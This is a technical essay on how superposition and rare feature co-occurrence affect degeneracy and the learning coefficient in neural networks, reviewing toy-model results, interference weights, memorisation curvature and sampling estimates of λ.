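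Neighbouring features in the toy model's polygons are above the threshold. The table uses the column lengths and biases that Chen and colleagues list for the pentagon and hexagon. The columns in both solutions are longer than 1, so their overlaps are larger than they would be at length 1.

| | Pentagon | Hexagon |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between neighbours | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| Largest overlap that the bias cancels | 0.28 | 0.62 |
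| Leak from a fully active neighbour | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Leakage as a share of the error on stored features | 28% | 26% |

In the hexagon, a feature starts to leak into its neighbours' outputs when its strength exceeds about 0.71, so the loss can determine the angles between features even if they never occur together.

A more negative bias would stop the leakage, but it would also reduce each feature's own output. The hexagon's current bias already sets a feature's output to zero when the feature's strength is below about 0.35. By the same loss formula, a regular hexagon with no leakage has a loss of at least 0.073, compared with 0.048 for the actual hexagon and 0.069 for the pentagon. The best solutions therefore have some leakage, which constrains their angles.

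In this model, the ReLU and the bias, rather than rarity alone, make features free to move, and only for pairs whose overlap is small enough. Sparsity helps by keeping several small overlaps from adding up. If a feature has an overlap of 0.1 with each of four others and a bias of −0.3, any three can be fully active without causing a leak, but all four together cause one. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) describes how an attacker could exploit this by slightly activating many interfering features at once. Such inputs affect the count of free directions only if they are in the dataset.

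### What never co-occurring changes

Olah and colleagues showed more directly how co-occurrence affects the weights by training a toy model on two sets of 100 features. Each input contained two random features from one set and none from the other, so features from different sets never occurred together. The weights between the sets varied more than the weights within them, and some of the between-set weights were very large and negative.

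The difference between leakage and disturbance explains this pattern. A large negative weight between features in different sets is harmless, because it only pushes the output of an absent feature further below zero. The same weight within a set would reduce the output of a feature that is sometimes active at the same time. A large positive weight causes leakage in both cases. So when two features never occur together, the weight between them can freely become more negative but not more positive. This can still matter, because a weight that can move freely in one direction counts as free in the learning coefficient.

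Olah and colleagues also trained models in which each feature was active on only one input in a thousand. The features did not form a regular arrangement, but the interference between them seemed to have an upper limit. They did not explain this pattern. A threshold would produce such a limit, since overlaps below it have no effect and overlaps above it cause leakage.

### Errors that return through inactive circuits

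In a network with several layers, signal that leaks out of a circuit can come back to it. Linsefors and Bushnaq give the clearest analysis of this, for their construction that packs T circuits, each with d neurons per layer, into a network with D neurons per layer.

Suppose one circuit is active. Some of its signal leaks into the inactive circuits that share its neurons, and the average squared size of this error in an inactive circuit is about d/D. The network's weight matrix includes the weights of all T circuits, whether or not they are active. In the next layer, each inactive circuit's weights therefore act on the error it received. Because of the shared neurons, a fraction of about d/D of the squared result reaches the active circuit. Adding up the contributions of T circuits gives T(d/D)². With z active circuits, the typical size of the error is

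√(zTd²/D²)

With D = 1,000, d = 10, T = 1,000 and z = 1, the error is about 0.3, compared with a signal of about 1, even though no two circuits are ever active together. If all circuits are used equally often, each is active on one input in a thousand. Doubling the number of circuits makes each one active half as often but raises the error to about 0.45. Further layers add more error, and with the original 1,000 circuits it would match the signal by about the eleventh layer.

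Without a threshold, the errors would grow by a factor of √(Td/D) in every layer, which is about 3.2 in this example. Linsefors and Bushnaq prevent this by requiring that small errors have no effect on inactive circuits, so the neurons used only by inactive circuits stay off. Errors can then pass only through the few neurons that an active circuit uses.

This protection failed in their hand-coded test with 557 rotation circuits. With one circuit active, the formula predicts a mean squared error of about 0.009 in the second layer and 0.036 in the fifth, but the measured error at the fifth rotation was at least 1, as large as the signal.

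According to Linsefors and Bushnaq, the errors grew large enough to switch on neurons that should have been off. These neurons let through more errors, which switched on more neurons, a process they call a "seizure". The seizure seemed to begin in the signals that mark inactive circuits as off. The theory predicted the errors well as long as they stayed small.

The dependence on T comes from this construction and isn't a general law. *Block structured computation in superposition* packs circuits without error when exactly one is active. But Linsefors and Bushnaq's construction shows that rare circuits can interact even if they never co-occur.

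We can use the same averages to estimate how much a circuit's weights matter when it is inactive. In the example with 1,000 circuits, suppose changing one circuit's weights causes a squared error of δ² when that circuit is active. This adds δ²/1,000 to the behavioural loss averaged over all inputs. When another circuit is active, the change also causes a squared error of about (d/D)²δ², or δ²/10,000, in that circuit's output. The effect on the loss through other circuits is therefore about a tenth of the effect through the changed circuit itself.

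This interaction does not necessarily use up more free directions. If one circuit is active and no neuron switches on or off unexpectedly, the circuit's neurons carry at most d independent values in each layer. Its output then depends on at most d² combinations of that layer's weights. Errors can change which combinations matter, but the limit is the same as it would be without them. If the errors switch neurons on or off, the output can depend on different combinations for different inputs, and the number of constraints can rise.

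Large language models may also have ways of suppressing errors. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites a study in which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim perturbed such models and found evidence of error correction for specific features. If networks generally correct small errors, leakage would constrain their parameters less than the overlaps alone suggest.

### Interference weights

Researchers at Anthropic have studied leakage through the connections between features. A virtual weight is the strength of the direct connection between two features, or between other interpretable parts of a network such as tokens. Researchers calculate it by multiplying the network's actual weight matrices along the path between them. Some virtual weights, called interference weights, are side effects of superposition.

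Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of interference weights. Under the first, interference is the difference between each weight and the weight that an ideal, larger network without superposition would have. Under the second, a weight counts as interference if removing it lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged. They compared two training runs of a toy model with 100 features and 20 dimensions, starting from different random weights. The useful weights were clearly positive in both runs, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other.

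In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) applied the second definition to a trained transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Their model had one layer and about 2.9 million parameters, which they expanded into 331 million virtual weights. They measured each virtual weight's effectiveness, which is how much it changes the model's predictions. For a sample of these weights, they also measured helpfulness, which is how much the loss increases on average when they remove the weight.

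One of their examples is a clear case of leakage. The model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. After the token "IN", as in the capitalised word ACETYLCHOLINE, the largest direct virtual weight favours the continuation "utions". Although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, the weight still makes the prediction slightly worse whenever it has an effect.

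The effect is small because other paths through the network favour other continuations much more strongly. The weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from the same token. Competition between possible outputs therefore limits the damage, much as the bias does in the toy model.

Across the whole network, most virtual weights have little effect. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by 0.01 nats, from about 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, almost half lowered the loss on average and about 40% raised it, although many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The total harmful effect in the sample was about 8% of the total helpful effect. In each group of connections, the most effective helpful weight had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one.

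These results support a weaker version of the assumption about rare co-activation. Unwanted interactions are common but mostly weak, and training appears to keep the strongest connections useful. In an earlier study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, Anthropic researchers found that many virtual weights connect features that were never active together across millions of tokens. Such weights, even large ones, have no effect on those inputs.

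However, a virtual weight that can be removed is not a free direction in parameter space, because the transformer has more than 100 virtual weights for every parameter and cannot change them independently. For example, 256 numbers represent the token "IN", and together with the output matrix they determine its direct weights to all 4,096 next tokens. Changing one of the 256 numbers changes most of these weights. If 15% of the weights mattered, the 256 numbers would still have to meet about 600 requirements.

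Turner and colleagues do not claim to measure degeneracy. They point out that their measure of effectiveness relies on a local quadratic approximation, which the learning coefficient is designed to improve on.

### Dense circuits in a trained network

The modularity argument also requires that circuits share few parameters. Theoretical constructions usually ensure this by connecting each circuit to only a small fraction of the neurons, but circuits in trained networks are not always connected so sparsely.

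In *Compressed Computation*, Adam Newgas trained a network to compute the logical AND of every pair of 100 inputs, of which exactly three were active at a time. In the standard version, one layer of 1,000 neurons had to encode the answers for all 4,950 pairs, and another matrix read them out. The network learned a dense solution, in which every neuron depended on every input and contributed to every output, rather than the sparse solution that theory suggested.

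Each neuron's incoming weights took only two values, typically about 0.1 and −0.25, in a pattern that looked random. For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups, according to their weights on the two inputs. In a simplified version of the circuit, the readout adds the responses of neurons that have the same weight on both inputs and subtracts the responses of the others. The result is 1 if both inputs are active and 0 otherwise. The other inputs add noise, but most of it cancels because the readout averages over many neurons.

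In this network, rare co-activation does little to separate the weights. Any particular pair of inputs is active together on about one example in 1,650, but each input is active on 3% of examples, about 50 times as often, and its weights can affect the result each time. Each of these weights also helps compute the ANDs of the other 98 pairs that include that input.

Newgas found that the network shares neurons between pairs even when it has enough neurons to give each pair its own. One reason is weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, which favours spreading a computation over many neurons. Newgas also estimates that the dense circuit is less noisy than the sparse one when fewer than about √n/log²m inputs are active, for n neurons and m inputs. This explanation is only approximate. With 1,000 neurons and 100 inputs, the limit is about 1.5, ignoring constant factors, yet the network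 learned the dense circuit with three active inputs.

The training loss can also determine whether a network has any leakage at all. When trained on squared error, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's 50-neuron network avoided leakage by computing only half of the 100 features. With every higher power of the error they tried, from 2.5 to 8, it computed all 100 about equally well.

In the packed network, each feature shares at least one neuron with up to about 54 of the other 99 features, and on average only two features are active. Most outputs should therefore be near zero, and leakage into them is a major source of error. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built similar networks by hand, and choosing sets of neurons that overlapped less lowered the loss from 1.7–1.9 times the trained network's loss to 1.1–1.4 times.

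A network can seem to pack computations without doing so. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) examined the original version of this 50-neuron model, designed by Braun and colleagues. Its architecture unintentionally mixed other inputs into each target output, and the network's advantage came from predicting this mixture. When Bhagat and colleagues removed the mixing, the network did no better on sparse inputs than one that computes only 50 of the features. This criticism does not apply to Newgas's network, which had a different task without such mixing.

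*The Ball and the Box* (2026) warns more generally that learned solutions may not work the same way as theoretical ones, and that a low average error can be misleading. In a layer with very many outputs, the expected share of wrong outputs can be below 10⁻²¹ even though at least one output is wrong on most inputs.

Newgas's result may not carry over to deeper networks. The network has only one layer that does computation, and its inputs arrive separately, not in superposition. Linsefors reports preliminary experiments in which one-layer networks also learned dense circuits. When Linsefors added noise to the inputs to imitate errors from earlier layers, the circuits used fewer neurons. If this holds in general, the errors that superposition causes would push deep networks towards the more separate circuits that the modularity argument depends on.

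## Exact degeneracy or degeneracy at a finite loss scale

Interactions between features that are rarely active together are usually weak, so whether they use up free directions depends on how small a loss increase one counts. In the limit that defines the learning coefficient λ, where the loss scale ε goes to zero, frequency makes no difference unless the features never occur together. Suppose a parameter w, whose best value is 0, affects the loss only when two features occur together, which happens on one input in a billion. Moving w away from 0 then raises the loss by about 10⁻⁹w². The factor 10⁻⁹ changes the constant in the volume formula but not the exponent, so w still counts as a full parameter.

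The answer can be different at a finite loss scale ε. If w can only vary over a range of about 1, the loss does not restrict it further until ε falls below about 10⁻⁹.

### Counting with a given amount of data

Suppose features occur independently, each on 0.5% of inputs (p = 0.005), and parameters range over about 1. One parameter affects the loss only when a particular feature is active, and another only when two particular features are both active. Moving either parameter by w raises the loss by w²/2 on the inputs where it has an effect. Averaged over all inputs, the curvature (the second derivative of the loss) is p = 0.005 for the first parameter and p² = 0.000025 for the second.

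For a Bayesian learner with n data points, ε = 1/n is a natural choice because a loss increase of 1/n lowers a parameter setting's weight by a factor of about 2.7. Urdshals and colleagues get the same scale from compression. In a model without degeneracy, their code stores each parameter to a precision of about 1/√n, which corresponds to differences in loss of about 1/n.

With 10,000 data points, ε is 0.0001, which lies between the two curvatures. The first parameter has to stay within 0.2 of its best value, while the second can move by 1 and raise the loss by only 0.0000125. So the feature uses up a direction, but its interaction with the other feature does not.

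The cut-off is gradual in practice. *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (Watanabe, 2026) studies networks in which only the last layer learns. One step of the calculation implies that, if the learner's starting distribution has a spread of 1, a direction with curvature h counts as nh/(1 + nh) of a parameter. Here, nh is the expected number of times the feature, or pair of features, appears in the data.

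| Data points n | Expected appearances of the feature | Its parameter counts as | Expected appearances of the pair | Its parameter counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.0025 | 0.002 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 1.00 | 25 | 0.96 |

With 100 data points, the feature has probably not appeared yet, and neither parameter counts for much. With a million, the pair has appeared about 25 times, and both parameters count almost fully. The argument that sparsity preserves free directions therefore works best between 1/p and 1/p² data points, which here means between 200 and 40,000. For features that occur on one input in 10,000, the range is 10,000 to 100 million.

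How much a parameter counts depends on how many interactions it affects as well as how often they occur. If the second parameter affected a feature's interactions with 99 others instead of one, its curvature would be about 0.0025, and with 10,000 data points it would count as 0.96 of a parameter. If each of the 4,950 pairs among a hundred features had its own parameter, the small fractions would add up to 990 parameters, ten times as many as the features' own. Leakage needs only one active feature, so its curvature is proportional to p and it counts like the first parameter.

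These curvatures are averages over all possible inputs. In a dataset of 10,000 inputs, about 78% of the pairs would never occur together. Directions that matter only for such a pair do not change the behavioural loss on this dataset at all, so they are free at every loss scale, including the exact limit.

### The scale built into estimates of λ

Published estimates of λ already involve a finite scale, because the sampling method has a setting called the inverse temperature that controls how far the parameters can move from the solution. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, describe it as a "resolution dial". They split the statistics of text into modes, patterns that link a sequence of tokens to what follows, and rank them by strength. They prove that, under certain assumptions, estimates of λ are insensitive to modes below a threshold that depends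 on the data. The estimates therefore describe a version of the data without its weakest patterns.

Lau and colleagues' original setting corresponds to a loss scale of about log n / n, or 0.0009 for 10,000 data points. In the example above, the feature is still detectable at this scale, but the pair is not. Chen and Murfet note that researchers often use other settings because the sampler behaves better, so two estimates of λ for the same network may refer to different scales. They do not study superposition, but if rare combinations of features are among the weak modes, estimates of λ will not reflect the constraints these combinations impose.

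Bushnaq and colleagues suggest choosing ε to suit the question. For example, if several networks learn the same task from different random starting points, the variation between them could set the scale.

### How much data the exact limit needs

In *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* (SLT is singular learning theory), Dmitry Vaintrob argues that in most networks the exact limit applies only with unrealistically large amounts of data. The post's example is a 256-parameter network with one input, 128 tanh neurons, one output and no biases, which has to output zero for every input. It does this if all 128 outgoing weights are zero, whatever the incoming weights are. Vaintrob concludes that the loss fixes 128 parameters in the limit, which would make λ equal to 64.

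Vaintrob estimates what a learner with limited data can detect by writing the network's output as a sum of Hermite polynomials, a standard family of increasingly wiggly curves. The loss is the sum of the squares of their coefficients. Because tanh is very smooth, the coefficients of the wigglier curves are tiny. For incoming weights of up to 1, the square of the k-th coefficient falls roughly as e^(−π√k), and only odd k occur. A learner with n data points cannot detect squared coefficients well below 1/n, so it can detect about four of them with 10,000 data points and about ten with a million. Each detectable coefficient adds at most about 1/2 to λ, so the measured value should be at most about 2 with 10,000 data points and 5 with a million, far below 64.

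Vaintrob predicted from this that estimates of λ would grow with the square of log n. Results from a sampling experiment matched the prediction, although Vaintrob warns that sampling at such fine scales is unreliable.

The value of 64 was wrong, however. In the comments on *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, Vaintrob accepts this correction, which came from a reader and from Watanabe. Watanabe's paper gives the exact value for H neurons with one input and one output:

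λ = (H + s² + s) / (4s + 2)

where s is √H rounded down. For 128 neurons this is about 5.65. The value of 64 would be correct if the incoming weights stayed at fixed random values and only the outgoing weights learned.

Training the incoming weights lowers λ because shrinking them makes the output smoother. Suppose none of them exceeds n^(−t), for some small positive t. This adds Ht to the exponent of the volume, but it weakens the constraints on the outgoing weights, which then add only about 1/(16t). The smallest possible sum is √H/2, which is 5.66 for 128 neurons, almost exactly the true value.

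With the corrected limit, eleven or twelve detectable coefficients are enough, which by the estimate above takes at least a few million data points. That is a lot for a network with 256 parameters, but not astronomical. Vaintrob maintains that the main objection still stands, and the estimate supports this for wide networks. With 10,000 neurons, the exact λ is 50, which requires about a hundred detectable coefficients and roughly 10¹⁹ data points. Even with 128 neurons, the exact value is nearly three times too high for a learner with 10,000 data points.

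The objection depends on the type of network. A commenter points out that in a linear network with two layers of weights, λ does not grow with the width, and Vaintrob agrees. For the task of outputting zero from a single input, λ is 1/2 at any width. Vaintrob notes that the coefficients shrink more slowly in networks with ReLUs, so the figures for tanh do not apply to most of the networks in which researchers have studied superposition.

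Watanabe instead concludes from the same problem that exact degeneracy matters even in wide networks. With 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 neurons, λ is 500,000 if only the last layer learns and at most about 13,737 if both layers learn, even though training both layers doubles the number of trainable parameters. But the theorem assumes far more data points than neurons, and it does not establish how many more are needed to reach the limit.

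Another post by Vaintrob, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, adds that the theory's guarantees require the degeneracy to be exact. Superposition makes this hard to satisfy, because arbitrarily small interference is enough to give a flat direction some curvature. The direction is then no longer degenerate in the exact limit, though it still counts as degenerate at a coarser loss scale.

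### Why the formula worked in the toy model

In the toy model of superposition, Chen and colleagues saw the switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at 600 to 700 data points. If their scaling of the loss is right, the same asymptotic theory predicts the switch at about that point. This seems to contradict Vaintrob's claim that the asymptotic limit needs enormous amounts of data.

The two results probably do not conflict. Vaintrob makes an exception for models with around 20 parameters, and the toy model has 18. The difference in curvatures is more informative. Each of the toy model's six features is active on one input in six, so 600 data points contain about 100 examples of each. The features never occur together, so co-activation adds no weak constraints that would appear only with more data. By the formula nh/(1 + nh), a parameter with a curvature of 1/6 already counts as 0.99 of a parameter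 at n = 600. The tanh network, by contrast, always has weaker constraints that take more data to detect.

If each feature appeared on only one input in 10,000, then 600 data points would contain about 0.06 examples of each on average, and there would be little reason to expect the formula to work. Chen and colleagues caution that the formula is asymptotic and that theory alone may not be able to establish whether it holds at a given n. They advise against reading much into their results below about 400 data points, where it becomes hard to tell which polygon a sample belongs to.

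### Memorised examples and flat directions

Language models give a practical example of parameters that matter on very few inputs. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for the directions in parameter space that models use to recite memorised text.

Earlier research had found that the loss on a single memorised example is sharply curved, because small changes to the relevant weights destroy the memory. Merullo and colleagues averaged the curvature over many examples and found that the directions used for memorisation look flat, because each memorised example depends on its own directions, which hardly affect other examples. Directions that many inputs share keep a moderate curvature. For example, a direction with a curvature of 1 on one input in 10,000 averages 0.0001, while a direction with a curvature of 0.05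 on every input averages 0.05. Merullo and colleagues write that the sharp directions largely cancel out, but "dilute" would be more accurate, since the contributions in their measure are never negative.

Their method approximates the curvature of each weight matrix from statistics of the activations entering it and the gradients at its output. They find the main directions of the activations and of the gradients, and each pairing of an activation direction with a gradient direction defines a component of the weight matrix. A component's estimated curvature is the average squared activation along the first direction times the average squared gradient along the second. They keep the components with the highest curvature and set the rest to zero.

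They applied this to OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, using statistics from about 20 million tokens. In three of its 32 layers, they kept the components that made up 60% of the total curvature. The share of memorised training passages that the model could recite exactly fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. For a separate set of historical quotations, it fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Other abilities suffered to varying degrees:

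| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text provided | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts without a source | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model reasoned exactly as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Recall of facts seemed to depend on how common they were. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, barely changed, while accuracy on the rarest, such as a company's chief executive, fell by 78%. The frequency ranking is approximate because it comes from a related model with different training data.

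They also trained an image classifier with 86 million parameters on a dataset in which 10% of the labels were random, so the model could learn those labels only by memorising them. The edit reduced its recall of the random labels from 81.6% to 3.5% and raised its accuracy on new images from 67.0% to 71.7%, so at least some of the low-curvature components had been lowering that accuracy.

The evidence that curvature identifies memorisation is weaker for the language model than for the image classifier. In OLMo-2, removing the smallest components of a weight matrix, without measuring curvature, suppressed memorised text about as well as the curvature-based edit. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation is imperfect and that a low-curvature component might serve a precise, sophisticated computation rather than memorisation. They did not measure superposition or the learning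 coefficient.

### Whether rarely used directions are free

Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a summary for general readers, explains that a direction is flat when moving along it changes the loss for very few examples. Calling such a direction degenerate can be misleading, because the loss on those examples still changes.

The edit to OLMo-2 raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next token, from 19.04 to 22.84. The average loss therefore rose by about 0.18 nats per token, which is too large to be negligible. Each removed component may have had little curvature, but the edit set many of them to zero at once, a much larger change than the small movements that curvature describes.

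A direction that stores memorised text may not count as free even at the scale ε = 1/n. Suppose a passage appears ten times in the training data, and a direction has a curvature of 1 on those ten inputs and zero on all others. Its average curvature h is 10/n, so nh = 10 and the direction counts as 0.91 of a parameter, however large the dataset is. It looks free only at a coarser scale. With a billion inputs, its average curvature is 10⁻⁸, which is too small to register at ε = 10⁻⁴.

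Whether the direction counts as degenerate therefore depends on what we are counting for. A Bayesian learner weighs parameter settings by their average loss, so rare behaviour should count in proportion to its frequency when we predict which solutions the learner favours. Average loss is a poor guide to which parameters someone can change safely, because it may hardly rise even if the model completely loses a rare ability. One remedy is to compute the behavioural loss only on the inputs where that ability matters. The direction used for the memorised passage then has a curvature of 1, so it is clearly not degenerate.

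A task's average frequency may also not be enough to predict whether ordinary training preserves it. According to *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026), models learn tasks in order of frequency, and in small models the updates from common tasks undo what the model has learned about a rare one before it appears again. In one experiment, the researchers kept a task's overall frequency the same but varied its spacing by adding N examples once every N batches. The model learned the task about equally well when N was small, but did worse when N was larger. The average loss over the whole dataset is the same function of the parameters for every N, so counting free directions in that loss can't predict this difference.

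## What measurements show and which experiment would decide

Outside small or idealised networks, researchers have to estimate the learning coefficient λ by sampling, and nobody seems to have done this while changing only the degree of superposition. Two searches of recent preprints found no such study from 2026. The closest work, the follow-up to the toy model, tracked estimates of λ over a range of sparsities, but changing sparsity changes the data as well as the degree of superposition.

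### Estimating λ by sampling

The usual method starts from the trained weights w* and wanders around them. At each step, the sampler moves a little down the slope of the loss, adds random noise and pulls the weights slightly back towards w*. As Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, explain, the ideal sampler visits a setting w with probability proportional to

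exp(−nβ L(w) − γ‖w − w*‖²)

where n is the number of data points, β is the inverse temperature and γ is the strength of the pull. The estimate is the average rise in loss multiplied by nβ:

λ̂ = nβ · (average of L(w) − L(w*))

(Furman and Lau print 1/β where the formula needs β, which appears to be a slip.)

One-parameter examples show why this works. Without the pull, the estimate equals λ exactly in each of these cases. For the loss L = w², the average of w² is 1/(2nβ), so the estimate is 1/2. For L = w⁴ the estimate is 1/4, and a free direction adds nothing.

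With the pull, a direction of curvature h counts as nβh/(nβh + 2γ) of a parameter. At nβ = 1,000 and γ = 1, a direction with curvature 0.1 counts as 0.98 of a parameter, but at γ = 100 it counts as only 0.33. A stronger pull (larger γ) or a higher temperature (smaller β) therefore makes weakly constrained directions look free.

Furman and Lau compared estimates of λ with exact values in deep linear networks and found close agreement up to 100 million parameters. In a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, the estimates matched those from a slower sampler that uses the whole dataset at every step. This evidence is weaker because nobody knows the ReLU network's exact λ. Sampling with small batches of data also removes the formal guarantee that the samples are unbiased.

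### How the estimates fail

Some of Chen and colleagues' estimates of λ for the toy model were negative, although the true λ never is. This happened at very degenerate solutions with high loss, when they used the same sampler settings for every solution. If the steps are too large, the sampler can move to a solution with lower loss, which can make the average change in loss negative. For example, with n = 5,000 data points and β = 1/log n, nβ is about 587, and a sampler that left the pentagon and settled around the hexagon would give an estimate of about −3.6 instead of 7.

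Chen and colleagues report that even the negative estimates ranked the solutions in the right order. For more accurate values, they chose the step size by hand for each group of solutions and discarded any run in which more than 5% of the samples had a lower loss than the starting point. The estimates for the hexagon and the 5⁺ solution, which have the same exact λ, still differed by 0.9, and the standard deviations across runs were 0.6 and 1.3. Storing the sixth feature raises λ by only 1.5, so a single run could easily miss that increase.

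Larger networks usually have no exact value to check estimates against. Urdshals and colleagues warn that estimates may be systematically biased and that they change with the inverse temperature, although in theory they should not. The one setting that theory singles out, β = 1/log n, was too unstable in their experiments. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), a larger nβ reduces bias by keeping the sampler near the solution, but the sampler then moves less and its estimates are noisier.

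*From Global to Local* (2025) notes that the standard sampler can return plausible but inaccurate values without warning when the step size is too large. A variant that adapts the step size to each parameter returns invalid numbers instead, so the researcher knows that something went wrong.

Using behavioural loss would prevent negative estimates, because there would be no better solution for the sampler to find. The sampler could still drift to a distant solution or explore too little of the nearby region.

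### The December 2025 tests

In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) used estimates of λ to study when the toy model moves from one solution to another. The hypothesis, which comes from chemistry, is that the time a transition takes depends exponentially on the change in free energy. Free energy is the sum n · (loss) + λ log n, which determines which solution a Bayesian learner prefers.

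Lakkapragada trained 60 toy models for 4,500 steps each and estimated λ at 100 points during training. A transition was any stretch in which the smoothed loss fell by at least 10% of its total fall. The logarithm of the transition time rose with the change in free energy, but a cruder way of detecting transitions reversed the slope. Lakkapragada calls the result inconclusive. An earlier test used networks that learn addition modulo 53. Of 500 networks, 168 went from memorising the training examples to generalising, and their slope had the expected sign, though the fit was poor. Neither test varied the number of features or dimensions, so neither shows how superposition affects λ.

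Lakkapragada did vary the size of the problem in three other kinds of model. The first was a polynomial of degree d, which has d + 1 coefficients and should have a λ of (d + 1)/2. The estimates were lower, especially when the inputs covered a narrow range. The loss scale explains this better than Lakkapragada's suggestion that a restricted range lets different coefficients give the same function, because two different polynomials cannot agree on a whole interval. For inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, the twentieth power never exceeds 0.000001, so its coefficient barely affects the loss. Some of the polynomials also had about 1,000 coefficients but only 500 data points to determine them.

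The second was a linear network with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and r hidden units, for which theory gives λ = 100r − r²/2. The fitted curve had the right shape, with main terms of 87.3r − 0.429r². At r = 100 these terms give about 4,440, compared with an exact value of 5,000.

The third was an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. λ grew almost exactly linearly with the width of that layer. The data always had exactly as many independent dimensions as the narrow layer, so the network never needed superposition and the experiment didn't test it. Each extra unit in the layer also added 256 weights, which could by itself explain the linear growth.

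### Evidence from language models

Studies of language models have tested parts of the three arguments. One approach to the modularity argument is to look for parts of a network that interact little. Apollo Research did this with its local interaction basis, which chooses new coordinates for each layer. The method drops directions along which the activations barely vary, or which have no effect on the next layer, and aligns the rest with the directions that affect the next layer most. The team then deleted interactions between coordinates, weakest first, until performance suffered. They used principal components, which are coordinates based only on how the activations vary, as a baseline.

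The new coordinates always needed fewer interactions than the baseline in small image classifiers, but they helped little in language models. Interactions became slightly sparser in TinyStories-1M, a very small model trained on simple stories. For GPT-2 Small, Apollo Research's summary reports no gain, while the paper describes a slight and noisy one. With either set of coordinates, the team could delete 80–95% of GPT-2 Small's interactions before the loss rose by 0.1.

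Superposition may explain the weak result, because the method allows no more features than a layer has dimensions. But the team also suspected that a larger dataset might explain why the method did better on TinyStories-1M. They did not compare networks with different amounts of superposition. Also, sparse interactions are not the same as a low λ.

Dabbah and Boag (2024), in *Feature Targeted LLC Estimation Distinguishes SAE Features from Random Directions*, estimated λ for single directions inside GPT-2 Small. They treated the activation along one direction in layer 9 as the network's only output, with values below a threshold set to zero. The estimate then measures how tightly that output constrains the weights before it. They compared 500 random directions with 500 features from a sparse autoencoder, which describes activations using more directions than the layer has dimensions.

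The estimates averaged 61 for the features and 22 for the random directions, and the best single cut-off misclassified only 0.4% of the directions. When Dabbah and Boag instead measured the effect on the model's final predictions, the averages were much closer, at 53 and 48. Random directions could have scored higher than features, because each one mixes many features and might depend on more weights. All the directions came from the same network, so the comparison cannot show the effect of more or less packing. The estimates are tiny for a network with 124 million parameters, which suggests that they refer to a coarse loss scale.

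Parameter decomposition is an attempt to count a network's separate operations, which would help assess the third argument. The version that Braun and colleagues introduced in January 2025 looks for simple components that add up to the network's parameters, with as few as possible needed for any input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) calls that version impractical because it needs too much computation and is too sensitive to its settings.

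*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a later, less compute-intensive version of the method to a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. It split the model's 24 main weight matrices into pieces that each read from one direction and write to one direction. The method allowed up to 38,912 pieces but used 9,972, of which about 205 mattered at any position in the text. Each matrix has a rank of at most 768, so 18,432 such pieces would be enough to reproduce all 24 exactly. On this count, the network has fewer pieces than its matrices have dimensions.

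But a piece can contain more than one circuit. The paper describes a hand-built network that packs 64 circuits into layers of 21 neurons, in groups of eight that share their input or output neurons. The eight circuits in a group can merge into one piece without making the decomposition any less accurate, so the count is least reliable where circuits are packed most tightly. The researchers saw signs of such merging in some decompositions, and they use an extra penalty to discourage it.

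The remaining pieces, which an input supposedly does not need, cannot vary freely either. The researchers searched for the most harmful way to weaken them. After 20 search steps, the model's predictions had diverged from the original predictions by 0.83 on a standard measure, and after 320 steps by 40. Deleting all the matrices produces a divergence of 67.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) provide other evidence in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*. They took models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, moved the parameters in random directions, and repeated tests of language, mathematics, coding and safety. The scores stayed the same up to some distance and then collapsed. The stable region was larger in larger models, and a model with half a billion parameters had no clear one. But a small step in the worst direction destroyed every ability they tested.

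This does not show that larger models are more degenerate. The tests score answers only as right or wrong, and the flat region disappeared when the researchers used the probabilities that the models assigned to answers. Also, the increase in loss from a small random step depends on the sum of all the curvatures, not on how many directions are curved. A thousand directions with curvature 1 raise the loss as much as 100,000 directions with curvature 0.01.

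Model size cannot be used as a proxy for superposition either, because larger models also differ in width, depth and the number of features they represent. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) found strong superposition in all four families of language models they analysed.

### Changing superposition directly

The same paper offers a way to control superposition in the toy model. At each training step, Liu and colleagues adjust the vector Wᵢ that stores feature i, using a setting g and the learning rate η:

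- for g ≥ 0, they subtract ηgWᵢ, which is ordinary weight decay and shrinks every vector;
- for g < 0, they add η|g|Wᵢ(1/‖Wᵢ‖ − 1), which pushes every vector towards length 1.

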